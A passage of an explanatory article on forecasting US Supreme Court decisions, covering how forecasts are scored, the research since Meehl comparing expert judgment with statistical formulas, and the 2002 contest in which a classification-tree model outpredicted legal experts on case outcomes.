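# When to trust models over experts: the evidence from forecasting court decisions

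## How court decisions are forecast and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting a court decision means stating, before a court announces its ruling, which side will win or how each judge will vote. Lawyers do this whenever they advise a client to settle or appeal. Social scientists have tried to do it with statistics since the 1940s and 1950s, and online crowds, betting markets and AI systems have since made forecasts too. Much of the research concerns the Supreme Court of the United States, whose nine justices rule on about sixty or seventy cases in each annual term, which begins in October. Several kinds of forecasters have predicted the same cases there, most famously in a 2002 contest between a statistical model and a group of legal experts. Their results can therefore help someone who has both an expert's opinion and a model's output decide when to go with the model.

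A forecast of this kind predicts how a court will rule, which is a separate question from whether the ruling will be right. Some legal thinkers have wanted to treat the two questions as one. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote in 1897 that by law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) compares this view with the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's objection that people who accept a legal rule use it to guide their conduct rather than to predict what a judge will do. The objection is strongest for judges themselves, because an accurate forecast of a judge's vote gives that judge no reason to cast it.

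### One case, from grant to decision

The tariff litigation of 2025 went through the usual stages, though faster than most cases. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate imports during a declared emergency. Importers and a group of states sued, and on August 29 they won in a federal appeals court. Five days later the government asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling. The party that asks for review is called the petitioner, and its opponent is the respondent. The government would win if the Court reversed the ruling and lose if the Court affirmed it.

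The justices choose most of their cases. They receive more than 7,000 petitions a year, and four of the nine must vote to hear a case, according to the U.S. Courts' guide, *Supreme Court Procedures*. Once the Court took the tariff case on September 9, forecasters had a specific decision to predict. They could read the lower court's opinion and look up each justice's past votes. They also had the legal question, which the Court set out in a short notice in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2025). In essence, it was whether the power to regulate imports includes the power to tax them. The grant itself was a clue that the Court might reverse, since justices who are content with a ruling have less reason to spend time on it.

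After the Court agrees to hear a case, the two sides file briefs. The Supreme Court's rules (2026) give the petitioner 45 days to file and the respondent another 30 to answer, and ordinarily require at least two more weeks before argument. A case that uses its full time reaches argument in about three months, but the tariff case took 57 days. By then a forecaster could read each side's best arguments and those of outside groups that had filed in support.

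Oral argument followed on November 5. Each side usually has half an hour, and the justices fill most of it with questions. These questions give outsiders their first direct evidence of how the justices view the case, but outsiders can misread them. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) gives the example of *Chatrie v. United States*, a dispute over police access to cellphone location records. The Associated Press reported after the hearing that the Court seemed inclined to allow the practice. The Court then ruled 6–3 that acquiring the defendant's records was a search under the Constitution.

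The justices vote in private within days of hearing a case. They heard this one on a Wednesday, so they would normally have voted that Friday. Outsiders do not learn the result then, and it is provisional, because on rare occasions a justice switches sides after reading the draft opinions. The Court can announce its decision at any time until its sitting ends in late June or early July. The length of the wait is some evidence of how the justices voted, since unanimous rulings tend to appear sooner than divided ones. The Supreme Court's docket for *No. 25-250* (2025) records that the Court affirmed on February 20, 2026, with Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh in dissent.

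Forecasters who commit later know more, so a fair comparison has to use forecasts made at the same stage of a case. In the 2002 contest, the model and the experts both made their forecasts before oral argument (Epstein, *Introduction to the Symposium*). Players of FantasySCOTUS, an online prediction contest, can enter a forecast soon after the Court agrees to hear a case and revise it as the decision approaches. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) used only each player's last forecast. Stiglitz's model forecasts at the end of oral argument.

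### Who makes the forecasts

According to Katz and colleagues, every forecast comes from a single person, a crowd, a model or some mixture of them. The single person is usually an expert, such as a law professor or an appellate lawyer. A crowd forecast pools many people's predictions, most simply by majority vote. A prediction market pools them through trading. People buy and sell a contract that pays one dollar if, say, the Court reverses, and a price of 40 cents serves as a forecast of a 40 percent chance of reversal.

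Models come in two broad kinds. A statistical model uses a fixed procedure, fitted to past cases, to predict a decision from coded facts such as which lower court ruled and what type of party appealed. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can work from the documents themselves. Stiglitz gave a language model the lower-court opinions, briefs and argument transcripts from about fifteen years of cases, and excluded press commentary so that the model could not draw on human forecasts.

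### Why courts suit the comparison

Forecasts of court decisions are easy to score. The Court either leaves the ruling below standing or overturns it at least in part, publishes the justices' votes, and decides by a known deadline. Katz and colleagues estimate that all but a small percentage of the votes fit into one of two categories. The record is also long, and researchers have run models on nearly two centuries of decisions.

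Some cases are hard to score as affirmed or reversed. Katz and colleagues dropped cases that settled or that the Court dismissed after agreeing to hear them, even when players had made thousands of predictions about them. The tariff dispute is hard to score because it was two cases, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Puzzle about Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) explains. One began in an ordinary federal trial court and the other in the Court of International Trade. The justices held that the dispute belonged in the trade court, affirmed the judgment in that case, and vacated the other judgment for lack of jurisdiction. A data set that has one row per docket number and counts a vacated judgment as overturned would record the government's single defeat as one "affirm" and one "reverse".

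A more serious weakness is the small number of cases in a term. The Court accepted 59 cases for argument for the 2025 term, according to Ballotpedia's newsletter *Robe & Gavel* (2026). With 60 cases, an accuracy of 70 percent has a standard error of about six percentage points, so a lead of three or four cases in one term may well be luck. Individual votes give more data (Feldman counts 495 in that term's 56 signed decisions), but justices often vote together, so nine votes in the same case are not nine independent tests.

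### Accuracy and the baseline

Case-level accuracy is the share of cases whose outcome a forecaster predicted correctly, and vote-level accuracy is the share of individual justices' votes predicted correctly. Suppose a forecaster had wrongly expected Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Barrett to side with the government in the tariff case but had called the other seven votes correctly. The forecast would have been a 5–4 reversal, which was the wrong outcome. A forecaster who expected the government to lose unanimously would have had only six votes right but the correct outcome. Feldman also points out that a method can get most votes in a case right and still miss the winner if its errors fall on the pivotal justices.

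A forecaster's score means little without a baseline, which is the score of a rule that needs no knowledge of the case. For the Supreme Court, the usual rule is to predict reversal every time. If the Court reverses in 40 of 60 cases, that rule is right in 40, or 67 percent. A forecaster with 70 percent accuracy is right in 42, two more than the rule.

Actual reversal rates are about that high or higher. Katz and colleagues found that always guessing "reverse" would have been right for 64.6 percent of cases and 61.5 percent of votes in the 2011 to 2016 terms. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates* puts the share of cases reversed since 2007 at 71.4 percent, so a forecaster with 70 percent accuracy would do slightly worse than one who always guessed "reverse". The rate also varies by term, from 62.7 percent in 2011 to 81.8 percent in 2021 and 74.6 percent in 2024. In *After Tense Terms,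 Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits*, Overley (2026) reported that the justices found fault with appeals courts less often in the 2025 term.

The reversal rate also depends on which cases are counted. Ballotpedia's figures for the six terms that Katz and colleagues studied give a combined rate of 69.8 percent, five points above theirs, because the two sources cover different sets of cases. A baseline taken from one set can therefore make a forecaster who worked on another look better or worse than they should.

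Forecasts of individual votes need a harder test, because anyone who knows which justices usually side together can predict many votes without reading the briefs. The 2026 article *Predicting the Court* tested four leading language models on every argued case of the 2025 term and found that much of their accuracy on votes reflected this ideological alignment.

### Scoring probabilities

Accuracy ignores how sure a forecaster was. A 51 percent chance of reversal and a 99 percent chance both count as "reverse".

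Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Of the outcomes a calibrated forecaster rates at 75 percent likely, about three quarters occur. Calibration is useful, but it doesn't show whether a forecaster can tell one case from another. In a court that reverses two thirds of the time, someone who gives every case a two-thirds chance of reversal is perfectly calibrated.

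The Brier score takes account of both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of cases, pᵢ is the stated probability of reversal in case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the Court reversed and 0 if it affirmed. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. In a court that reverses two thirds of the time, always answering "two thirds" scores about 0.22, which is the score a forecaster there has to beat.

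Take five invented cases and two forecasters, one who hedges and one who is always certain.

| Case | Outcome | Hedger's probability of reversal | Squared gap | Certain forecaster's probability | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversed | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Reversed | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Reversed | 0.7 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 4 | Affirmed | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
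| 5 | Affirmed | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Average | | | **0.108** | | **0.200** |

Both forecasters get the first four cases right and the fifth wrong, for an accuracy of 80 percent. The certain forecaster is closer on the four correct cases but still ends with nearly twice the hedger's Brier score, because the one confident miss adds more to the score than the hedger's five gaps combined.

The "certain" column also applies to experts who give only a verdict. A bare "reverse" has to count as a 100 percent probability of reversal, so the Brier score is the share of wrong answers. This puts experts who had no chance to state their doubts at a disadvantage against a model that reports probabilities.

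### Forward forecasts and backtests

A forward forecast is recorded before the decision. A backtest tries a method on cases the Court has already decided. Backtests make up much of the literature because they are quick and can cover hundreds of cases, whereas a forward test of sixty cases takes most of a year. But hindsight can distort their results. Katz and colleagues therefore allowed a simulated forecast to use only what someone could have known on the simulated date. For example, a player's accuracy as of February 2015 must not affect the weight of that player's prediction for a case from January 2015. Stiglitz trained on earlier terms and tested on the 2024 term, and warns that studies that split cases at random can put cases from the same term in both the training and test sets.

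Even when a model is trained only on cases decided before the ones it predicts, its inputs can contain information that gives the outcome away, a problem called leakage. A researcher who tries many versions of a method on the same old cases can also end up reporting the one that happened to fit. A forward forecast, made before the court decides, avoids these problems, provided that the forecaster also publishes the misses.

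### Three ways to defer to a model

Suppose a model puts the chance of reversal at 70 percent and an experienced lawyer puts it at 40 percent. Someone who always follows the model forecasts 70 percent. Someone who averages the two with equal weight forecasts 55 percent, so they still narrowly predict reversal. Under an override rule, the forecast is 70 percent unless the lawyer chooses to replace it with 40 percent, which changes the predicted outcome to "affirm".

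Always following the model makes sense if it is more accurate overall, even if the lawyer is more accurate on some cases that nobody can identify beforehand. Averaging the model's and the lawyer's forecasts helps most when they make different mistakes, and helps little if they tend to make the same ones.

When a case has only two possible outcomes, an override that flips a model's prediction either corrects an error or creates one. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of the cases they override. A lawyer who is right 65 percent of the time overall can still lower accuracy by overriding the model in cases where the lawyer is usually wrong.

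## Research since 1954 on expert judgment and statistical prediction

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas decades before anyone did so for Supreme Court decisions. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, brought together the early results and asked which of two ways of using the same information gives better forecasts. In clinical judgment, an expert weighs the facts of a case informally and reaches a view. Statistical or "actuarial" prediction applies a fixed rule to the same facts.

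As Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Meehl limited the question to problems with a short list of possible outcomes and facts that someone can code for a machine. Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. These limits allow for predicting whether a court will affirm or reverse, but not how the justices will explain their decision.

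The earliest study Meehl found dates from 1928 and concerned parole. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took the records of 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois parole board and gave each man one point for each of 21 favorable factors he had. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime. Of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Two prison psychiatrists had also assessed the men. When they expected a man to succeed on parole, they were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, against 86 percent for Burgess's rule. When they expected a violation, they were right 30 and 51 percent of the time, against 51 percent for the rule. The rule did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each kind of forecast, and it made a forecast for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

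Meehl found about twenty studies of this kind. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them, after correcting a scoring error in the only study that had seemed to favor the experts.

### How large the gap is

In the best-known synthesis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behavior and found that fixed procedures were on average about 10 percent more accurate than experts. If experts predicted 36 of a term's 60 Supreme Court cases correctly, a formula with that advantage would predict about 40 correctly.

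The average includes many ties. Grove and colleagues counted a comparison as a tie unless one method was substantially more accurate than the other. In Recht's summary, the formula won 46 percent of the comparisons, the experts won about 6 percent, and the remaining 48 percent were ties. Formulas also tended to win by larger margins than experts did. A tie usually favors the formula, since it tends to cost much less to run than an expert.

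Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found 67 studies in 56 years of research on mental health practitioners and arrived at a similar figure. In the 48 comparisons that met their strictest standards, statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate than clinicians. Recht reports that 52 percent of these comparisons favored the statistical method, 38 percent were about even and 10 percent favored the clinician. For predictions of violent or criminal behavior, the statistical advantage was 17 percent, according to Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment*.

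Grove and colleagues had hoped to learn when clinicians predict better than formulas, but found no clear answer. Formulas had the advantage across types of task, professions and levels of experience. The eight studies that favored clinicians shared no obvious feature, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the extra information clinicians had in many of them. Ægisdóttir and colleagues, however, found that the gap between formulas and clinicians varied with the type of prediction, the setting, the formula and the amount of information available.

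Much of this evidence is old, and some of it is poor. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined earlier reviews of tools that predict offending, and found that two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or before and that 89 percent had serious methodological flaws. Many used a legal or administrative decision as a stand-in for expert judgment, although a parole board may refuse release for reasons other than risk. The same group then ran a preregistered meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 31 studies that compared the two methods directly, with 45,673 risk judgments in total. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did, and the result held after corrections for study quality. The old finding therefore does not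 depend on the weak studies, at least for offending. Applying it to appellate courts is still an extrapolation, because these reviews concern what individual people go on to do.

### Why simple formulas do well

A formula gives the same forecast whenever it receives the same facts, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein 2009) notes that experts who see identical case information on two occasions frequently reach different conclusions. This inconsistency makes their forecasts less accurate. Suppose the Court reverses in 70 percent of a group of cases that look alike on every coded fact. A formula that forecasts 0.7 every time has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A lawyer might also average 0.7, but forecast 0.9 in half of the cases and 0.5 in the other half for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The lawyer's expected score is then 0.25, which is worse than the formula's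 and no better than forecasting 0.5 in every case.

A formula also gives each cue the same weight in every case. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compares two applicants to a graduate program, one with an entrance test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Most people would agree that a strength in one measure should make up for a weakness in the other, but few know how the scores are distributed or how well each predicts success, so they have no sound basis for deciding how many test points a higher grade average is worth. A statistical procedure estimates this once, from data on past students, and applies the same estimate to every applicant.

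A third advantage of statistical prediction is that it can take account of base rates. Meehl thought that clinicians went wrong partly because they ignored how common an outcome was. Suppose that the Court reverses in 70 percent of cases, and that a lawyer can use oral argument to identify the winner 65 percent of the time, whichever side that is. When the lawyer concludes from the argument that the Court will affirm, the chance of reversal falls only to about 56 percent, so "reverse" is still the better prediction. A lawyer who always relies on oral argument will be right in 65 percent of cases, whereas someone who always predicts "reverse" will be right in 70 percent.

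Recht argues that the result follows almost by definition from how researchers keep score. Put all cases with the same coded facts into one group, and let q be the share of them that the Court reverses. If a forecaster states probability p for every case in the group, the average Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q. The best possible forecast from those facts is thus a rate, and estimating rates is what statistical methods do. Recht calls this a rigged game, since the choice of coded data and average scores largely settles who will win. The argument has a condition, though: past rates have to resemble future ones. Recht notes that statistical rules often lose accuracy quickly as the population changes. At the Supreme Court, the replacement of one justice in nine can make old voting patterns a poor guide.

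### The lens model equation

Psychologists have a formula that separates the sources of an expert's success and failure. It comes from the lens model, which treats both the outcome and the expert's judgment as things that one can predict from the same set of cues. In a court case the cues might be the lower court, the type of petitioner and the political direction of the ruling below. The researcher fits one linear formula that predicts the outcomes from the cues and another that predicts the expert's forecasts from the same cues. Tucker published the usual form of the equation in 1964:

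rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ, or achievement, is the correlation between the expert's forecasts and the outcomes.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula fitted to them, and measures how predictable the environment is from these cues.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the expert's forecasts and the formula fitted to those forecasts, and measures how consistently the expert uses the cues.
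- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas, and measures how well the expert's weights match the weights that work.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive when the expert picks up something real that a linear formula of these cues misses.

Suppose Rₑ is 0.6, Rₛ is 0.7, G is 0.8 and C is 0.1. The first part of the equation is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.336, and the second is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.714, or about 0.057. The expert's forecasts correlate 0.39 with the outcomes, which is the sum of the two parts. A formula fitted to the expert's own forecasts is perfectly consistent, so Rₛ becomes 1 and the second part becomes zero. Its forecasts correlate 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, with the outcomes. The correlation is higher still, at 0.60, for the formula fitted to the outcomes.

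The expert could close the gap with better insight into individual cases. To match the copy, the expert would need to raise C from 0.1 to about 0.25, and to match the best formula, to 0.46. Whether replacing a particular expert with a formula loses anything depends on how much that expert sees beyond the cues, which is an empirical question.

In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth collected the statistics of this equation for 259 task environments from 78 papers. They found that people's achievement was fairly high on average, so experts who lose to a formula may still be worth listening to. They also found that people can perform about as well cognitively in noisy environments as in predictable ones, so an expert with a poor record may be using the cues sensibly in a field where the cues predict little.

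### Models that outpredict the expert they copy

Real data show a similar effect to the rise from 0.39 to 0.48 in the invented example. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge from the personality test profiles of 861 patients whether each had a psychosis or a neurosis. He then built a linear model of each psychologist's judgments. In 26 of 29 cases, the model predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist it was based on. Researchers call this bootstrapping. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that human judgment is noisy enough to substantially reduce its accuracy.

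Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested how much the experts' weights mattered. They built linear models with random weights, fixing only whether each cue raised or lowered the prediction, and compared them with the judges, models of the judges, and models that gave every cue equal weight. The table shows how closely each method's predictions correlated with the true values in five studies.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
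|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

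Random weights did about as well as the experts' own weights, and equal weights did better in every row. The experts evidently knew whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction, but their judgment of how much each cue mattered added little. Some of these comparisons are weak, because the admissions committee's 0.19 is based on only 23 graduate students and the "experts" who predicted grades were themselves students.

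Equal weights beat regression in three of the four rows that have both. Regression estimates its weights from data, so with few cases it fits chance patterns in the sample. Dawes estimates that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per cue to do better than equal weights. Goldberg's study, where regression won easily, had 78 patients per cue, while the grade studies had nine students per cue. By this rule of thumb, a Supreme Court term of sixty cases can support a model with three or four cues. A more elaborate model needs data from many terms, including years when the Court had different members.

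Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that models of experts predict better than the experts themselves. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74 percent of the firms, and the models of the officers were right about 72 percent. Goldberg reanalyzed the data after correcting for the skewed distributions of some of the financial ratios, and most of the models then did better than the officers they were based on. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were right for 80 percent of the firms.

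Experts are still needed to choose which cues a model uses. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of patients' biopsies and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the 193 patients lived, but a statistical model that used the features the doctors had coded did predict survival. According to Dawes, people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining it into an overall judgment. For forecasting court decisions, this suggests using a lawyer's reading of a case as an input to a model rather than letting the lawyer make the final prediction.

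### The broken leg

Meehl supplied the classic argument for letting experts overrule a formula. In his example, an actuarial table gives a 90 percent chance that Professor Glotz will go to the movies on a Friday, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the injury will put the chance near zero, but the table doesn't account for it. A comparable fact in a Supreme Court case might be that the party that won in the lower court has stopped defending the ruling.

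Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice such things but did not think this exempted them from scrutiny. If an expert claims to know when a case is different, one can count how often the expert is right on those occasions. In a 1989 article in *Science*, quoted by CogSci Summaries, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote, "When operating freely, clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'".

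A lawyer who overrules a model can catch every real exception and still do worse than the model. Suppose the model gets 70 percent of ordinary cases right, and a term of 60 cases also contains two "broken legs", cases in which a rare fact outside the model changes the outcome. The model gets both wrong, so a lawyer who spots them and overrules it gains two cases. But suppose the lawyer also overrules the model in eight ordinary cases that only seem special. On average, the model would have been right in 5.6 of those and the lawyer is right in 2.4, a loss of 3.2 cases. Overall, the lawyer finishes about one case behind the model. Bail decisions in which judges overrule risk scores provide a large real-world record on the same problem.

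The number of "broken leg" cases, in which an expert knows a decisive fact that the model lacks, depends on what information the model can use. The formulas of Meehl's day could use only what a clerk had coded. Recht points out that language models can now process detailed health records, and they can also process briefs and transcripts. For example, a language model given a respondent's brief can detect a concession that a model using only the lower court and the issue would miss.

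### Experts who know more than the model

Defenders of expert judgment often object that the studies put experts at a disadvantage. Doctors do not normally diagnose from a sheet of test scores, and a lawyer who sees only the coded facts of a case cannot use most of a lawyer's skills. The objection is fair for some of the research. The psychologists in Goldberg's study saw only the eleven scores that the model used, and Dawes's 1979 statement that no study had shown clinical judgment to be superior covered only comparisons "based on the same codable input variables".

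In many other studies, however, the experts had more information than the model. Kahneman and Klein note that the algorithms in Meehl's original review used only a subset of the information available to the clinicians, but predicted better almost every time. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes an admissions committee that had more information than the formula but predicted less well than single variables did. Extra information can even hurt, as Grove and colleagues found when clinicians did relatively worse with evidence that included a clinical interview, the kind of source experts tend to value most. The closest equivalent in court forecasting is oral argument.

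Medicine provides the best counterexamples. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) combined 12 studies in which physicians and scoring systems predicted, within a day of admission, which patients would die. The physicians were better at distinguishing patients who would die from those who would survive. Their odds ratio, a measure of this ability, was nearly twice as high as the scoring systems' (95 percent confidence interval, 1.19 to 3.08 times as high). *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) likewise found that rules for diagnosing disease were rarely better than doctors' judgment.

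A physician at the bedside can see how a patient looks and responds, and the score leaves out much of this information. But the intensive care result may also overstate the physicians' skill, because a doctor who expects a patient to die can influence the decision to continue treatment. Some forecasts may therefore help bring about the outcomes they predict. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who decides that certain diners will tip badly, serves them carelessly and gets a bad tip. Lawyers who forecast Supreme Court decisions from outside the Court have no such influence, and they work largely from public documents.

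### Where experts become skilled

Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgment, and Klein for studying firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were remarkably good. When they wrote together, they agreed that intuition becomes skilled only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and people can learn those cues through enough practice with prompt, clear feedback. Klein's nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that an infant had a dangerous infection before the blood test showed it. The infection produced real signs, and the nurses had seen many infants and soon learned what became of each. The price of a stock, by contrast, already reflects whatever public information might predict its movements, so traders have few valid cues to learn.

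Kahneman and Klein also warn that people feel confident when the evidence is consistent, even if it is flimsy or repetitive, and that a mistaken intuition feels no different from a sound one. A lawyer's strong conviction that the model is wrong about a case is therefore weak evidence unless the lawyer has been right in such disagreements before.

Philip Tetlock followed political experts' forecasts of strategic and economic events for about fifteen years and published the results in 2005. In Kahneman and Klein's account, the experts did no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this mainly to the difficulty of the task, because they consider large historical developments too complex for anyone to forecast. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tetlock's later work found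 that "superforecasters", who used structured methods and checked their calibration regularly, beat both unstructured experts and purely statistical approaches. Supreme Court forecasts, which resolve within months, seem to be among the more tractable forecasting problems.

Opinions differ on whether law meets the two conditions. Goldfarb and colleagues say that legal reasoning arguably does, but they work for or with a company that builds evaluations out of expert judgment, and they offer no data on legal forecasts. James Shanteau, who sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform, listed court judges among the poor performers, along with stockbrokers and clinical psychologists. Neither classification is much evidence of how well lawyers predict judges' decisions, which is a different skill from reasoning well about the law or deciding a case.

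The Court's decisions do seem regular, since the same justices sit together for years, reverse far more often than they affirm, and often vote along familiar ideological lines. Practice is harder to get. A specialist who follows all sixty cases a term for twenty years will see about 1,200 decisions, and most lawyers follow far fewer. A chess master, by contrast, learns the result of every game at once and builds up, on one estimate, a store of 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Feedback from the Court is clear but slow. In the tariff case, more than three months passed between argument and decision, by which time a lawyer may have forgotten being unsure.

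Kahneman and Klein also found that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and unskilled at others. An appellate lawyer constantly practices judging whether an argument is sound, but gets much less practice turning that judgment into a probability of reversal. Dawes advised clinicians to write down their predictions about their patients and check them later, so that they would recall their misses as easily as their successes. A lawyer who did this for every case would have a better guide than memory when deciding whether to overrule a model.

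## The 2002 Supreme Court contest between a model and legal experts

In the fall of 2002, law professors Theodore Ruger and Pauline Kim and political scientists Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn asked 83 legal experts to predict how the Supreme Court would rule in cases it had not yet heard. They ran a statistical model on the same cases and posted both sets of forecasts on a public website before oral argument. This put the experts' predictions on record where they could be checked, which is roughly what Dawes had advised clinicians to do.

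The model correctly predicted 75 percent of the term's outcomes, while the experts correctly predicted 59.1 percent. *The supreme court forecasting project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) calls the result notable because the model did not use the specific law and facts of each case, which lawyers train for years to analyze.

### Six facts and eleven trees

The model had unusually good data to learn from. The same nine justices had sat together since August 1994, and *Nine Justices, Ten Years* (Jackson and Vignarajah, 2004) reports that no earlier group of nine had lasted a full decade. Since 1837, a new justice has joined the Court about every two years. By 2002 these nine had decided 628 cases together, so the team could fit the model entirely to past votes by the same justices whose votes it had to predict.

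According to Martin, Quinn and colleagues, in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, the team coded six facts about each case:

- the federal circuit, or region, that the case came from
- the area of law
- the type of petitioner, such as an employer, an injured person or the United States
- the type of respondent
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
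- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

All six variables were available before oral argument, and observing them required no legal expertise. The team chose them because they were easy to get and seemed likely to matter, and did not try to derive them from a theory of how justices decide.

The model used classification trees to turn these facts into forecasts. A tree is a sequence of questions about a case, and each answer leads to another question or to a forecast. A computer finds the questions that best sort the past cases. The team built eleven trees, choosing the versions that best predicted cases not used to fit them.

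The first two trees predicted whether a decision would be unanimous, one for liberal decisions and the other for conservative ones. If only one of them predicted unanimity, the team used that prediction as the forecast. If neither or both did, the team counted the votes predicted by the other nine trees, one for each justice. These trees predicted liberal or conservative votes, which the team translated into votes to affirm or reverse. A liberal vote counted as a vote to reverse if the lower court's ruling had been conservative, according to the Supreme Court Forecasting Project's website.

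*Grutter v. Bollinger*, a challenge to affirmative action at the University of Michigan's law school, shows how Justice O'Connor's tree worked. The Sixth Circuit had upheld the school's use of race in admissions, which the team coded as a liberal ruling on civil rights. The tree's first test was whether the ruling below was liberal. Because it was, the tree forecast a vote to reverse without using any other facts, but O'Connor voted to affirm. The companion case, *Gratz v. Bollinger*, concerned Michigan's undergraduate admissions. It had the same coded facts and so got the same forecast, which was correct. The two programs used race in different ways, but none of the six facts captured the difference.

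A conservative ruling would have led to further questions. For example, the tree predicted that O'Connor would affirm a conservative ruling from the Second Circuit, which includes New York. Martin and colleagues warn against concluding that O'Connor affirms such rulings because they come from there. They think the pattern probably results from how the justices select cases.

Some trees used the predicted vote of another justice. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the project describes the tree for Justice Souter, which essentially predicts that he will vote the same way as Justice Ginsburg. This was reasonable, since Jackson and Vignarajah found that the two agreed in 85.6 percent of decisions over ten terms. But when they did vote together, a wrong forecast for Ginsburg made the forecast for Souter wrong too.

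### The experts

The team looked for experts much as a client would, by reading their work, checking their experience and asking knowledgeable colleagues. Of the 83 who took part, 71 were academics and 12 were appellate attorneys. Thirty-eight had clerked for Supreme Court justices, 33 held named professorships, and five were current or former law school deans.

Each expert predicted up to three cases in their own specialty. The team wanted three experts for every case but didn't always get them, and collected 171 usable forecasts for 68 cases. The experts received the lower court's opinion and references to the briefs, and could consult anything else they liked. Experts on the same case did not discuss it.

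Each expert predicted "affirm" or "reverse" for the Court as a whole and for each justice. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that this format excluded the partial holdings and doctrinal nuances that lawyers care about, but they needed answers they could compare directly with the model's. The experts also did not give probabilities.

After each forecast, the team surveyed the expert about what had mattered in making it, and got responses for 65 percent of the forecasts. In about two thirds of these responses, the expert rated the justices' policy preferences on the issue as important. Experts also gave great weight to the Court's earlier opinions, which the model did not use. Large majorities considered three of the model's six facts unimportant: the circuit, the type of petitioner and the type of respondent.

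There is little evidence that the experts lost because they ignored these three facts. The fact that appeared most consistently in the justices' trees was the ideological direction of the lower court's ruling, which was in all of them except the one for Justice Stevens, who the model predicted would vote liberal almost every time. Much of the model's success may therefore have come from ideology, which many of the experts were considering too.

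### The scores

The Court heard 76 cases that term, and the team left eight out of the analysis. The Court had dismissed three without an opinion and split evenly in two without revealing the individual votes, and the results of the other three were too ambiguous to code. The team counted a decision as "reverse" if the Court vacated the lower court's ruling or overturned any part of it.

| | Model | Experts |
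|---|---|---|
| Outcomes predicted correctly | 51 of 68 (75.0%) | 101 of 171 (59.1%) |
| Votes predicted correctly | 400 of 600 (66.7%) | 1,015 of 1,494 (67.9%) |

The team used a standard test to estimate how often chance would produce gaps this large between two equally accurate forecasters. For outcomes, it would happen 2.5 percent of the time (p = 0.025), which researchers conventionally count as significant. For votes, it would happen 57 percent of the time, so the experts' small lead there is little evidence that they were better at predicting votes. We still need to explain how the experts could match the model on votes and fall 16 points behind on outcomes.

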